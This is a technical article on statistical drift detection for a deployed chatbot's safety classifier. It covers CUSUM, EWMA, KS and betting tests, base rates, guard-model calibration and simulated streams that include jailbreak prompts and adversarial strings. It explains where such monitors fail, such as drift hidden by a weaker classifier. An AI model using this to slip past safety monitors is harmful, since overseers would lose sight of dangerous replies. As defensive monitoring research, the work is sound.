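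*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for the standard detectors, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, which is fully determined by its average, γ. If γ is a million replies, the chance of a false alarm in the next 100,000 is about 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, however long the detector has already been running.

Some researchers set a stricter goal and limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the delay in detecting a change. The stricter goal suits an auditor who will make one serious accusation better than an engineer who can easily investigate a false alarm.

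### The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two whole sets of scores. For any value x, let F_w(x) be the share of the latest w scores that are at or below x, and F_ref(x) the same share in the reference window. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 80% of the reference scores were at or below 0.30 and only 65% of the latest ones are, the gap at 0.30 is 0.15. The window moves forward one reply at a time, and the operator raises the alarm when the largest gap passes a limit.

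With this test, the operator doesn't have to guess what the drift will look like. The average score may rise, or the scores may spread out while the average stays the same, and either change opens a gap that the test can detect. The ordinary p-value isn't valid here, because the operator tests again after every reply. Leong instead set the limit by experiment, running the detector on 50 streams without drift, recording the largest value each one reached, and taking the 97th percentile of those values. This limit suits streams of about the same length, but the chance of a false alarm is higher on a longer stream.

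The KS test is poor at detecting changes in rare events. Suppose the flag rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% and the scores are otherwise unchanged. The gap at the flagging limit is then 0.005. With a window of 10,000 replies and a very large reference, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.0136 or more somewhere in the scores in one test out of 20, so the KS test would usually miss the change. A simple count of flags would reveal it, because the operator would expect 50 flags in 10,000 replies, give or take about 7, and would see 100. The KS test treats a gap of 0.005 the same wherever it occurs, even though a gap that size is ordinary noise near the middle of the scores and a very large change at the flagging limit.

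### The exponentially weighted moving average

A simpler chart follows a single number, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Anthropic's 2026 probe smooths its scores within a reply in the same way. Here x is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for an unflagged one, or it can be the score itself:

A_t = r × x_t + (1 − r) × A_(t−1)

The weight r determines how quickly old replies fade. With r = 0.0002, a reply from 5,000 replies ago counts about 37% as much as the newest. If the scores of single replies have standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the average A_t settles at σ × √(r / (2 − r)). The operator raises the alarm when A_t is more than L of its standard deviations from its normal value. With a normal flag rate of 0.5% and L = 4, the upper limit is about 0.78%.

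An EWMA is easy to read because its value at any moment estimates the current flag rate, and a slow upward drift shows on the chart well before the EWMA reaches the limit. Its weakness is that r fixes the size of change it detects best. A small r averages out more noise and picks up slight, lasting changes, but makes the chart slow to react to a large one. The operator usually has to find L by simulation or from tables.

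Wang and Xie describe another use for the moving average, as part of a more elaborate detector. A CUSUM chart has to be set to detect a particular change, so the detector uses the moving average to estimate the new flag rate and gives the chart that estimate as its target.

### CUSUM, with a worked example

Page's 1954 work introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up the evidence for a change, reply by reply, and starts again from zero whenever the total would go negative:

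T_t = max(0, T_(t−1) + ln(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t)))

The alarm goes off when T passes a threshold b. The restart lets the chart detect a change whose starting date is unknown. T measures only the evidence since it was last at zero, so a quiet month before the change doesn't offset that evidence. The operator stores one number and updates it with one addition, however long the service has been running.

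Suppose the hardware chain's chatbot writes 10,000 replies an hour, the classifier normally flags 0.5% of them, and the operator wants to know if that doubles to 1%. A flag is twice as likely after the change as before, so each flagged reply adds ln(0.01 / 0.005) = ln 2, or about 0.693. An unflagged reply is slightly less likely after the change, so it adds ln(0.99 / 0.995), or about −0.005.

One flag therefore cancels out about 138 unflagged replies. Flags normally come about once in 200 replies, so the total keeps sinking back to zero. After the change they come about once in 100 and the total climbs. Its average gain per reply is

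0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 ≈ 0.00194

With a threshold of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, the delay is roughly 13.8 / 0.00194, or 7,100 replies, which takes about 43 minutes at 10,000 replies an hour. In that time the classifier flags about 71 replies instead of the usual 36 or so.

Setting the threshold b to ln(1,000,000) keeps γ at a million replies or more. Each run of the chart starts at zero and ends either in an alarm or back at zero. While nothing has changed, the ratio f₁/f₀ averages 1, so the running product of the ratios behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at 1. The chance that it reaches e^b before the run ends is at most 1 in e^b. The chart therefore needs at least e^b runs on average to raise a false alarm. Each run takes at least one reply, so γ is at least e^b, or a million replies.

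This minimum is very loose because the proof leaves out how many replies most attempts would need to get anywhere near the threshold. A million replies is about four days of traffic, and few operators would want a false alarm that often. But with these numbers, Wang and Xie's sharper approximation puts γ at about 800 million replies, or nine years. An operator who was content with a false alarm every million replies could lower the threshold to about 7.1 and cut the delay to around 3,700 replies.

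CUSUM is designed to minimise the worst-case delay for a given γ. According to Wang and Xie, Lorden proved in 1971 that its delay is close to the minimum, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the minimum. Both proofs assume that the designer knows f₀ and f₁.

In practice nobody knows f₁ in advance, so the operator sets it to match the smallest change that would matter. The chart will then also detect larger changes. If the flag rate jumped to 2%, the chart above would raise the alarm after about 1,500 replies. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. At a flag rate of 0.7%, the total no longer climbs on average and reaches the threshold only by chance, after about 90,000 replies. An operator can also run several charts side by side, each set for a different change.

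One of the charts should be set to detect a fall in the flag rate. The rate may fall if the chatbot starts writing shorter replies or the classifier stops recognising dangerous ones. In a chart set to detect a drop from 0.5% to 0.25%, each unflagged reply adds about 0.0025 to the running total and each flag subtracts 0.693. With the same threshold, detection takes longer, about 18,000 replies, because a missing flag is weaker evidence than an extra one.

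Running many charts increases false alarms, as repeated tests do. Fifty charts together give up to 50 times as many false alarms as one. The operator can compensate by adding ln 50, about 3.9, to every threshold, which lengthens each detection delay by about 28%.

### Testing by betting

The newest of the four methods treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and bets, before each reply, that its score will be above the normal average μ₀. Afterwards the gambler's wealth W changes to

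W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × (x_t − μ₀))

where λ_t is the stake. The gambler may choose it in any way from earlier scores, so long as wealth can't become negative. If the average really is μ₀, the bets are fair and nobody can expect to profit from them. A gambler who gets rich anyway has found evidence that the average has gone up.

The operator raises the alarm when W reaches 1/α. For α = 5%, that means turning £1 into £20. If nothing has changed, the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality (1939). This is because a fair game has no winning strategy. If the chance of ever reaching £20 were more than 1 in 20, a gambler could stop at £20 and end up with more than £1 on average.

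The operator can check the wealth every hour, or after every reply, and the total risk of a false alarm stays below 5%, because the limit covers the chance of a false alarm ever occurring. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives when researchers checked them after every ten respondents, while an always-valid test of this kind stayed below 5%.

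Betting also requires less knowledge of the scores than CUSUM does. The scores have to lie within known bounds, as probabilities do, and the operator has to know their normal average, but their distribution can otherwise have any shape. For simple flags, though, the two methods are closely related. If μ₀ is 0.005 and the stake is about 1.005, each flag doubles the gambler's money and each unflagged reply reduces it by about 0.5%. These factors are the ratios f₁/f₀ from the CUSUM example. The gambler multiplies the ratios, while the CUSUM chart adds their logarithms.

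The gambler lacks CUSUM's restart, which is a serious handicap on a long-running service. A gambler who kept making the same bet through a normal week of 1.68 million replies would lose nearly everything. If the flag rate then doubled, winning the money back would take about 1.3 million replies, or more than five days, while the CUSUM chart would detect the change in 43 minutes. A gambler who learns from past scores would bet less in quiet times and so lose less, but would still have losses to win back.

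*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by adding a new gambler with £1 at every reply. The operator adds up all the gamblers' money and raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/α. Gamblers who arrived long before the change may be broke, but those who arrive around the time it happens start fresh. While nothing has changed, the expected total can't exceed the number of pounds brought in, which is the number of replies so far. The total is at least 1/α at an alarm, so the average number of replies before a false alarm must also be at least 1/α. The guarantee now limits how often false alarms occur. Another version tracks only the richest gambler, and for the example above this is the CUSUM chart.

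In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) apply betting to a chatbot. They send the same prompts to the original model and the current one, score both sets of replies, and use a small neural network to choose the bets from earlier results. They divide each step's winnings by e^ε so that the operator can ignore changes smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. Because both models get the same prompts, a change in what customers ask can't cause a false alarm. But the operator has to keep the original model running, and the test uses prompts that the auditor sends rather than the record of live scores.

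### What live traffic does to these guarantees

The CUSUM calculations treat replies as independent. Real replies come in conversations, and as Xie points out, users adapt to the replies they get. Starting from zero, the chart in the example raises the alarm after only 20 flags in a row. Independent flags would practically never produce such a run, but one customer who spends two minutes rephrasing a forbidden question and gets two dozen flagged replies can set off the alarm alone. Counting each customer at most once a day would remove much of this problem, though it would also discard some of the evidence.

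Betting doesn't need independence, but it has another demanding requirement. The expected next score must be no higher than μ₀ after every possible history, including one in which the last five replies were flagged. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies the method to the tokens of a single answer, acknowledges that it may not meet this requirement. Its baseline is an overall average, and neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the expected score may sometimes be above the baseline even when nothing is wrong. The mathematical guarantee then doesn't cover the detector that the researchers ran.

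A wrong baseline does more damage. All four methods compare new scores with a reference estimated from a single period. Suppose the operator of the CUSUM chart measures a normal flag rate of 0.5%, but the true rate over the following months is 0.6%, for harmless reasons. The average time to a false alarm falls from about 800 million replies to about 3 million, or from nine years to two weeks. If the true rate is above about 0.72%, the chart's total climbs steadily and a false alarm comes within hours or days.

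*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a very similar case. One of the detectors it compares tracks how often a safety classifier gives a low-confidence verdict. The share of such verdicts was 6.1% in the data used to set up the detector and 7.3% in later traffic with no drift, a rise of about a fifth. The detector raised a false alarm on all 90 test streams. These were variations on one underlying stream, so the result is one failure repeated rather than 90 separate failures. It still matters because an operator also has only one stream.

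The operator could keep updating the reference, always comparing the latest scores with last month's. This avoids stale baselines but hides slow drift, because each month looks much like the one before. Leong froze the reference for this reason. Sometimes, though, there is no steady period to freeze. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for drift within long conversations, but even the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour got worse from the first turn. For one of the paper's measures, most versions of the detector had no alarm threshold that would keep false alarms to 5%.

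Changes in the flag rate over the day can also cause false alarms. Suppose the chatbot's flag rate is 0.44% in the daytime and 0.8% during eight quieter hours at night, when it writes 5,000 replies an hour. The average over the day is 0.5%, the rate the chart is set up for, but the total rises by about 22 over the night's 40,000 replies. The threshold is 13.8, so the operator can expect a false alarm on most nights.

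The remedy is a separate baseline for each hour of the week, which takes weeks of data to estimate. An hour with 10,000 replies has about 50 flags, so one week's data gives that hour's rate to within about 14%. Four weeks' data gives it to within 7%, if nothing else changes in the meantime. The KS test also has trouble with mixed traffic. Leong found that it raised false alarms 5.4 times as often until the limit was reset using representative data.

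### Rare behaviour and the cost of false positives

A flag rate that doubles from 0.5% to 1% is a large change in a fairly common event, but the behaviour that operators worry about most is much rarer. Suppose the chatbot normally gives 1 dangerous reply in 100,000, and after an update it gives 2 in 100,000.

With a perfect classifier, each flag still adds ln 2, and each unflagged reply subtracts about 0.00001. The average gain after the change is about 0.0000039 per reply, so with the same threshold the delay is about 3.6 million replies, or 15 days. The chart needs about 71 flags, as before, but they take much longer to arrive.

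If the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it flags about 501 replies in every 100,000 before the change and about 502 afterwards. A flag is barely more likely after the change, so it is very weak evidence that the change has happened. The detection delay is about 1.4 billion replies, or 16 years.

| False-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 replies, before and after | Delay in replies | Delay at 10,000 an hour |
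|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 → 2 | 3.6 million | 15 days |
| 0.001% | 2 → 3 | 6.4 million | 27 days |
| 0.05% | 51 → 52 | 140 million | 1.6 years |
| 0.5% | 501 → 502 | 1.4 billion | 16 years |

These delays all use the threshold of 13.8, which is stricter than necessary when each reply carries so little evidence. An operator who accepts one false alarm per billion replies could use a threshold of about 2.6 for the bottom row. The delay would then be about 170 million replies, which is still nearly two years.

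Misses do far less harm than false positives. If the classifier has no false positives but misses half of the dangerous replies, the operator gets half as many flags, all of them still correct. The change then raises the flag rate from 0.5 to 1 per 100,000 replies, and the delay doubles to about 7 million replies.

False positives bury the evidence in noise. In 3.6 million replies, a classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 18,000, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 130. The update adds 36 dangerous replies. The extra replies grow in proportion to the traffic and the noise grows only with its square root, so they do stand out eventually, but not for a very long time. When false positives greatly outnumber true ones, the delay is roughly

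delay ≈ 2 × b × FPR / (TPR × increase)²

where the increase is the rise in the share of dangerous replies, here 0.00001. The true-positive rate is squared, so misses cost more here than they do with a clean classifier. Missing half of the dangerous replies makes the delay four times as long. But even that is small beside the nearly 400-fold difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

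Detection is harder than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the false-positive rate is known and constant. The update raises the flag rate from 0.501% to 0.502%. Any harmless change that raises the false-positive rate by one five-hundredth of its value looks the same, and a new product name or a rainy weekend could do that. Even a service that handles 1.4 billion replies a week would have this problem.

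An operator can do better by feeding the chart full scores instead of flags. Each reply then adds ln(f₁(s) / f₀(s)) for its score s. D for the scores can't be lower than D for the flags, because the flags are a cruder version of the same data.

How far the limit for detecting drift should be above the limit for stopping replies depends on the classifier. In an invented example, half of the dangerous replies score above 0.99, but only 1 safe reply in 100,000 does. The operator keeps the existing limit for stopping replies and counts only scores above 0.99 for drift. The drift then raises the count from about 1.5 to 2 per 100,000 replies, and the delay in detecting it falls from 1.4 billion replies to about 18 million, or eleven weeks, even though the higher limit misses half of the dangerous replies. The higher limit would not help if the classifier's false positives scored as high as its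 true positives. The operator also has to measure how often safe replies score above 0.99, and at 1 in 100,000 it takes about 10 million replies from a normal period to see a hundred of them.

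## What a change in the flag rate can and cannot show

When a change in the flag rate sets off an alarm, the operator still has to find out whether the cause is traffic shift, behavioural drift or classifier degradation.

### The flag-rate equation

Let π be the true share of replies that are unsafe, t the classifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Some flags fall on unsafe replies and the rest on safe ones, so the flag rate r is

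r = πt + (1 − π)f

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same equation for medical surveys, where r is the share of subjects who test positive and π is the share who have the disease.

In the first worked example, π was 0.1%, t was 90% and f was 0.5%, so r was about 0.59%. Suppose r rises to 0.77%. This could mean that unsafe replies have tripled to 0.3% and the classifier hasn't changed, or that f has risen from 0.5% to 0.68% and the chatbot hasn't changed. Since most of the original flags were false positives, a modest change in f moves the flag rate as much as a very large change in π.

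Even π combines two things. Sort the requests into kinds, and let w_k be the share of requests that are of kind k and π_k the share of replies to them that are unsafe. Then

π = Σ w_k π_k

Traffic shift changes the traffic shares w_k, and behavioural drift changes the rates of dangerous answers π_k. Suppose 1% of the questions to the hardware chain's chatbot are about mixing chemicals. The chatbot answers 6% of those dangerously and 0.04% of everything else, so the overall rate π is about 0.1%. If chemical questions grow to 4.4% of the traffic, π triples. It also triples if they stay at 1% but the chatbot starts to answer 26% of them dangerously.

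The classifier's error rates also differ between kinds of request. If it often flags sound advice about wasp spray as unsafe, a summer with more people asking about it will raise the flag rate even if the number of unsafe replies does not increase.

### Drift that leaves the flag rate where it was

Suppose π doubles to 0.2% while t halves to 45%. The product πt is still 0.09%, and r goes from 0.5895% to 0.5890%. No test of the flag rate would detect that change. Yet the number of unsafe replies the classifier misses rises from 100 to 1,100 per million replies.

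One cause can produce both changes. A new version of the chatbot might give bad advice more often and word it in ways the classifier's training data didn't include. A smaller change in f can also hide drift. A fall in f from 0.50% to 0.41%, perhaps because the chatbot has started to write shorter replies, cancels out a doubling of π.

### How much the error rates move

The importance of these examples depends on how much t and f vary in practice. Most of the evidence comes from studies of guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Nearly all the models studied read a whole text at once, so the results apply to streaming classifiers only by analogy.

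*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that isolated the effect of added context by keeping each reply the same. The researchers collected 54,179 replies that eight language models had written to harmful questions. Five guard models judged each reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the question plus five Wikipedia passages of the kind a retrieval system might supply. The passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average, and between 5% and 15% for individual guard models. The researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

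Those replies answered harmful questions, so many were probably close calls, and verdicts on ordinary replies about paint rollers should be more stable. But the flag rate in the example is only 0.59%, so very few changed verdicts would be enough to move it. She and her colleagues also cite earlier work in which retrieval made chatbots themselves less safe, even when the documents were harmless. An operator who adds a retrieval system and shows the classifier the retrieved documents could therefore raise π and lower t at the same time.

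Replacing the chatbot's model can have a similar effect. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped replies to jailbreak attacks by which of ten models had written them. The F1 of one guard model, Llama-Guard, ranged from 44 on replies by Llama 2 to 75 on replies by Koala. Some of this spread has nothing to do with the guard model, because F1 depends on how many of the replies are harmful, and the groups seem to have been small, since two guard models scored 100 on one of them. Still, guard models trained on replies from several different models tended to vary less, as one would expect if unfamiliar writing were part of the problem.

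Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured more directly how much performance drops on unfamiliar text, though for classifiers of requests. Fomin trained probes on the activations of language models, using 105,000 requests from 18 datasets. On new requests from the same datasets, a probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. One reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless requests, so a probe can score well by recognising a dataset's style. But this can't fully explain the gap, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both.

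The lowest figures come from *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) that ran three current guard models on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy was 58% to 69%. The models missed 46% to 59% of the cases they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. Most of the datasets consist of attacks, including kinds that a general-purpose guard model may never have learned to recognise, so a hardware chain shouldn't expect its own figures to be this bad. It also shouldn't assume that the accuracy in a developer's report will hold for its own customers.

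A classifier whose scores were trustworthy probabilities would make much of this unnecessary. If 30% of the replies that scored 0.30 were unsafe, and likewise for every other score, the average score would equal π. Researchers check this by calculating the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right, and average the gaps. Of the nine guard models that Liu and colleagues tested, the best on replies had an average error of 11.4%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports errors of 9.5% to 26% for six established guard models on benchmarks held out from training, and 8.75% for the model it introduces. Errors on everyday traffic are probably much smaller, because most replies are plainly harmless. But to estimate a π of 0.1%, the operator would need the average score to be accurate to within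 a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### The assumption in the older methods

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) considers a diagnostic model used in an epidemic, when more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. The paper shows how to use the model's outputs to detect the shift and estimate the new share of patients who are ill, without any new diagnoses to check against. The model can be biased, inaccurate and badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each verdict for each true condition) is invertible.

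With two classes, the method amounts to solving the flag-rate equation for π:

π = (r − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that it fails when t equals f, because a test that is positive equally often for the sick and the healthy has the same positive rate however many people are sick. With t and f as in the example, the estimator gives a π of 0.30% for a flag rate of 0.77%.

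The estimate is right only if t and f haven't changed, which is harder to assume for a chatbot than for an epidemic. An influenza outbreak doesn't normally change the symptoms of influenza, but a drifting chatbot may well write its unsafe replies differently as well as give more of them. Even if only the traffic changes, t and f can change too, because they are averages over kinds of request and the mix of kinds is different.

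In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wanted only to detect that data had shifted. They compared methods on several datasets that they had altered in various ways. The best overall method passed old and new data through a previously trained classifier and ran a statistical test on its outputs, which is essentially what an operator does with a KS test on stored scores. They needed another method to judge whether a shift was harmful, and a model trained to tell old data from new tended to help. An operator could train one to distinguish March's replies from June's, then read the replies that it scores as most typical of June.

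### Holding the requests constant

The easiest way to rule out traffic shift is to compute a flag rate for each kind of request. In the hardware chain example, one of the three explanations for the rise to 0.77% is classifier degradation, in which case f rises to 0.68% on every kind of question.

| | Chemical questions, share of traffic | Flag rate on chemical questions | Flag rate on the rest | Overall flag rate |
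|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 5.9% | 0.54% | 0.59% |
| Traffic shift | 4.4% | 5.9% | 0.54% | 0.77% |
| Behavioural drift | 1% | 24% | 0.54% | 0.77% |
| Classifier degradation | 1% | 6.0% | 0.72% | 0.77% |

The breakdown can also speed up detection. At 10,000 replies an hour, the drift raises total flags from 59 to 77, which isn't far outside the normal variation of about 8 either way. The same drift quadruples flags on chemical questions, from 6 to 24.

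But the operator has to choose the right kinds of request in advance and needs another classifier to sort them, and that classifier also makes mistakes. Customers may also shift within a kind, for example from asking about bleach and washing-up liquid to bleach and acid. If the streaming classifier got worse only at judging replies about chemicals, the result could look exactly like the row for behavioural drift.

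A fixed set of test requests removes traffic shift. The operator sends the chatbot the same questions every week and scores the replies. Since the operator writes the questions, most of them can be risky ones. With 2,000 questions about mixing chemicals, the classifier would flag about 117 replies before the drift and 475 after it. This costs very little, and staff can read the replies if the numbers look odd. It works badly if the classifier's score depends mainly on the request. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in Llama Guard 3. On average, it gave a blank reply a 63% chance of being safe after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones.

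Faulkner and colleagues object that such tests measure performance on questions a researcher wrote, while live traffic may be quite different. A set written in March contains nothing about a drain cleaner that became famous in May. The replies also need to be fresh each time, because a text classifier with fixed weights always gives the same score to the same request and reply. Testing it again on March's replies can't reveal that it performs poorly on June's. Probes on activations are an exception, since a new version of the guarded model changes their input. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and checking them against labelled data each time.

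Replaying live requests avoids the problem of stale questions. The operator runs a sample of this week's requests through the old version of the chatbot and compares its replies with the ones customers received. Suppose that, out of 100,000 requests, the classifier flags 590 of the old replies and 770 of the new ones, and that for 400 requests it flags both. That leaves 190 requests with a flag only on the old reply and 370 with a flag only on the new one. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired verdicts, uses only these 560 requests. If nothing has changed, each should be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split of 190 to 370 is about 7.6 standard errors from even. Two separate samples of the same size with the same flag rates would differ by only about 4.9 standard errors.

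*SafeStart* (2026) uses this design to compare mixture-of-experts models with reduced versions of themselves on the same jailbreak requests. These models use only some of their weights, grouped into "experts", for each token, and an operator can save computation by using fewer experts. Among the five models tested after the researchers had fixed their main analysis, replies judged harmful became significantly more common in two and less common in two. The plan for a later test includes two classifiers and a rerun of the original model with the requests in a different order. The rerun is sensible because a model's replies can vary from run to run, so some verdicts will differ even when nothing has changed.

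Replay, like Richter and colleagues' test, requires the old version, which a business that rents its model may no longer be able to get. Only opening messages allow a clean comparison, because a customer's second message responds to the new chatbot's first answer. Replay also doesn't separate drift from classifier degradation, because the new version's style may raise f by itself. Staff can usually tell the two apart by reading the 560 pairs on which the verdicts differ. They would still miss unsafe replies that the classifier overlooked in both versions, and unflagged unsafe replies from the new version that replaced harmless ones.

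### Labelling a random sample

People can find those replies by reading a random sample, and the operator can use their labels to re-estimate t and f. But putting the new values into the Rogan–Gladen formula works poorly when unsafe replies are rare.

Suppose staff label 10,000 random replies. They should find about 10 unsafe ones and about 50 false positives, which puts f at 0.50%, give or take 0.07 percentage points. The operator knows r almost exactly from millions of replies, but r − f is only 0.09 points, so the error in f is nearly as large as the difference. The estimate of π is then 0.10%, give or take 0.08 points. Ignoring the classifier and counting the 10 unsafe replies also gives 0.10%, with a margin of only 0.03 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. In some samples f will exceed r, and the formula will return a negative share of unsafe replies. *On the limits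 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a language model's verdicts on pairs of review comments, sets such results to zero.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in a search of police crash reports for pregnancies, which occur in about one report in a thousand. It applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports where true cases are common. The hardware chain could do the same with its chemical questions, where r is 5.9%. An error of 0.07 points in f hardly matters there, provided staff measure f on replies to those questions.

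Reusing old values of t and f would save a lot of reading, but it can give badly wrong estimates. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using language models to grade other models' exam answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the estimate corrected with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma's answers, t − f was only 0.09, and because the formula divides by t − f, this greatly magnified small errors.

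An operator comparing an old version of a chatbot with a new one would be tempted to use the same error rates for both, though two versions probably resemble each other more than models from different companies do, and the hardware chain's t − f is high, at 0.895. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the share of unsafe replies in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how far the sample's flag rate differs from the overall flag rate. In biology, it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. In the hardware example, it would narrow the margin of error by about 7% compared with simply counting the unsafe replies in the sample, because flags that are mostly false positives add little information.

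Labels are most valuable on replies that the classifier didn't flag. In the hidden-drift example, π doubled and t halved. Staff who read only flagged replies would find 15% of them unsafe both before and after the change. Staff who read 10,000 unflagged replies would find about 1 unsafe reply before the change and 11 after it. Reading 10,000 replies at a minute each takes one person about four weeks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a live case in which there were no flags to read. A language model that checked transaction agents flagged nothing in one batch that contained faults, and no formula can recover an error rate from zero flags.

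Sometimes nobody is allowed to read the replies. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer customers settings with no data retention or with restricted human review. Under these settings, an operator can see every verdict but has no direct way to check whether it is correct.

### A second classifier

A second classifier, trained on different data, can sometimes help explain a rise in the streaming classifier's flag rate. If only the streaming classifier's rate rises, the cause may simply be text unlike its training data, such as the name of a wasp spray called Kill Zone. If both rates rise, classifier degradation is less likely, though the two may share a weakness. The comparison can't distinguish traffic shift from behavioural drift, and it requires running a second model on at least a sample of replies.

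The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges from different model families. The judges agreed closely on how often chatbots refused harmless requests but differed substantially on how often chatbots complied with harmful ones, which is what a safety classifier has to detect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no clear correlation between the averaged scores of several judges and human ratings of replies to adversarial attacks. So when two classifiers disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong but needs another way to find out which.

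Faulkner and colleagues tested whether a second model could tell if a guard model's verdict on a given text was correct. Given ten labelled examples from other datasets, GPT-5.4 judged the weakest guard model's verdicts correctly 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. For Qwen3Guard, the best version of this check raised the figure from 68% to 79%, but each version helped on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. When privacy rules kept even machines from reading the text, a small classifier used scrambled fingerprints of it instead, and the gains ranged from slightly below zero to about three points.

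These tests were also easier than live traffic in one respect, because the guard models were wrong so often. At the hardware chain, only about 0.5% of verdicts are wrong. If the second model caught two-thirds of those errors and wrongly marked 1% of the correct verdicts as suspect, three out of four of the verdicts it marked would be correct.

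## Tests on simulated streams and deliberately altered models

Operators rarely know exactly when a live chatbot changed, so it is hard to measure how quickly a detector notices a change using live data. Researchers therefore make the change themselves. Some switch the text in a stream at a known point, and others alter a model and compare its replies with the original's.

### Streams that turn harmful at a known point

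Leong evaluated the sliding-window KS test on streams of prompts, using four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small, with 86 million weights each, and Leong trained both on the same public set of safety examples. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight and nine billion weights, respectively, and Leong used them as released.

In each run, a classifier scores 800 prompts in a row. The first 500 are harmless. The other 300 come from one of five collections:

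- harmful prompts that another language model had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- long texts with a harmful passage somewhere inside
- real jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters added to mislead a classifier

With a window of 100, the first 100 scores become the reference, and the monitor can't raise an alarm until prompt 200. After that, it compares the latest 100 scores with the reference at every step. The delay is the number of steps between the switch at prompt 500 and the alarm. Each run also has a control stream of 500 harmless prompts with no switch. Leong counts a detection as valid only if the alarm comes after the switch and the control stream triggers no alarm. Four classifiers, five collections, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200) make 800 runs.

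The monitor made a valid detection in 694 of them, or 86.8%. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 steps, which would be about 14 seconds at the hardware chain's 10,000 replies an hour.

The other 106 runs had false alarms rather than misses. The monitor raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, but in 68 runs it did so before the switch, and in 45 it raised one on the control stream (seven runs had both problems). The false alarm rate on control streams was 2.0% with Text-Moderation and 9.5% with DeBERTa.

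Those percentages look small because the streams are short. A control stream has only 300 steps at which an alarm is possible with the smaller window, and 100 with the larger. Across all the controls, there were 45 false alarms in 160,000 such steps, or about one in 3,600. At the same rate, the hardware chain would get nearly three false alarms an hour. The chain would need a considerably higher alarm limit, which would make the delays longer than those Leong measured. Leong also set the limits on streams from the same pool of prompts as the controls, so the actual false-alarm rates may be higher.

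| Average delay in steps | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreak prompts | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Misleading strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Paraphrased prompts took 28 to 35 steps to detect with the two small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the two large ones. In a related test with DeBERTa, the alarm limit was a gap of 0.292. If every harmful prompt scores higher than nearly all the harmless ones, each harmful prompt that enters a window of 100 widens the gap by about 0.01, so the gap reaches the limit after about 29 prompts. This rough estimate is close to DeBERTa's average delay of 28.4 steps on paraphrased prompts. The large classifiers probably scored many of the paraphrased prompts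 within the normal range, so the gap widened more slowly.

The order of difficulty also depends on the classifier. The misleading strings gave DeBERTa its longest delay and Llama Guard 3 its shortest. An operator who changed classifiers would therefore have to measure the delays again.

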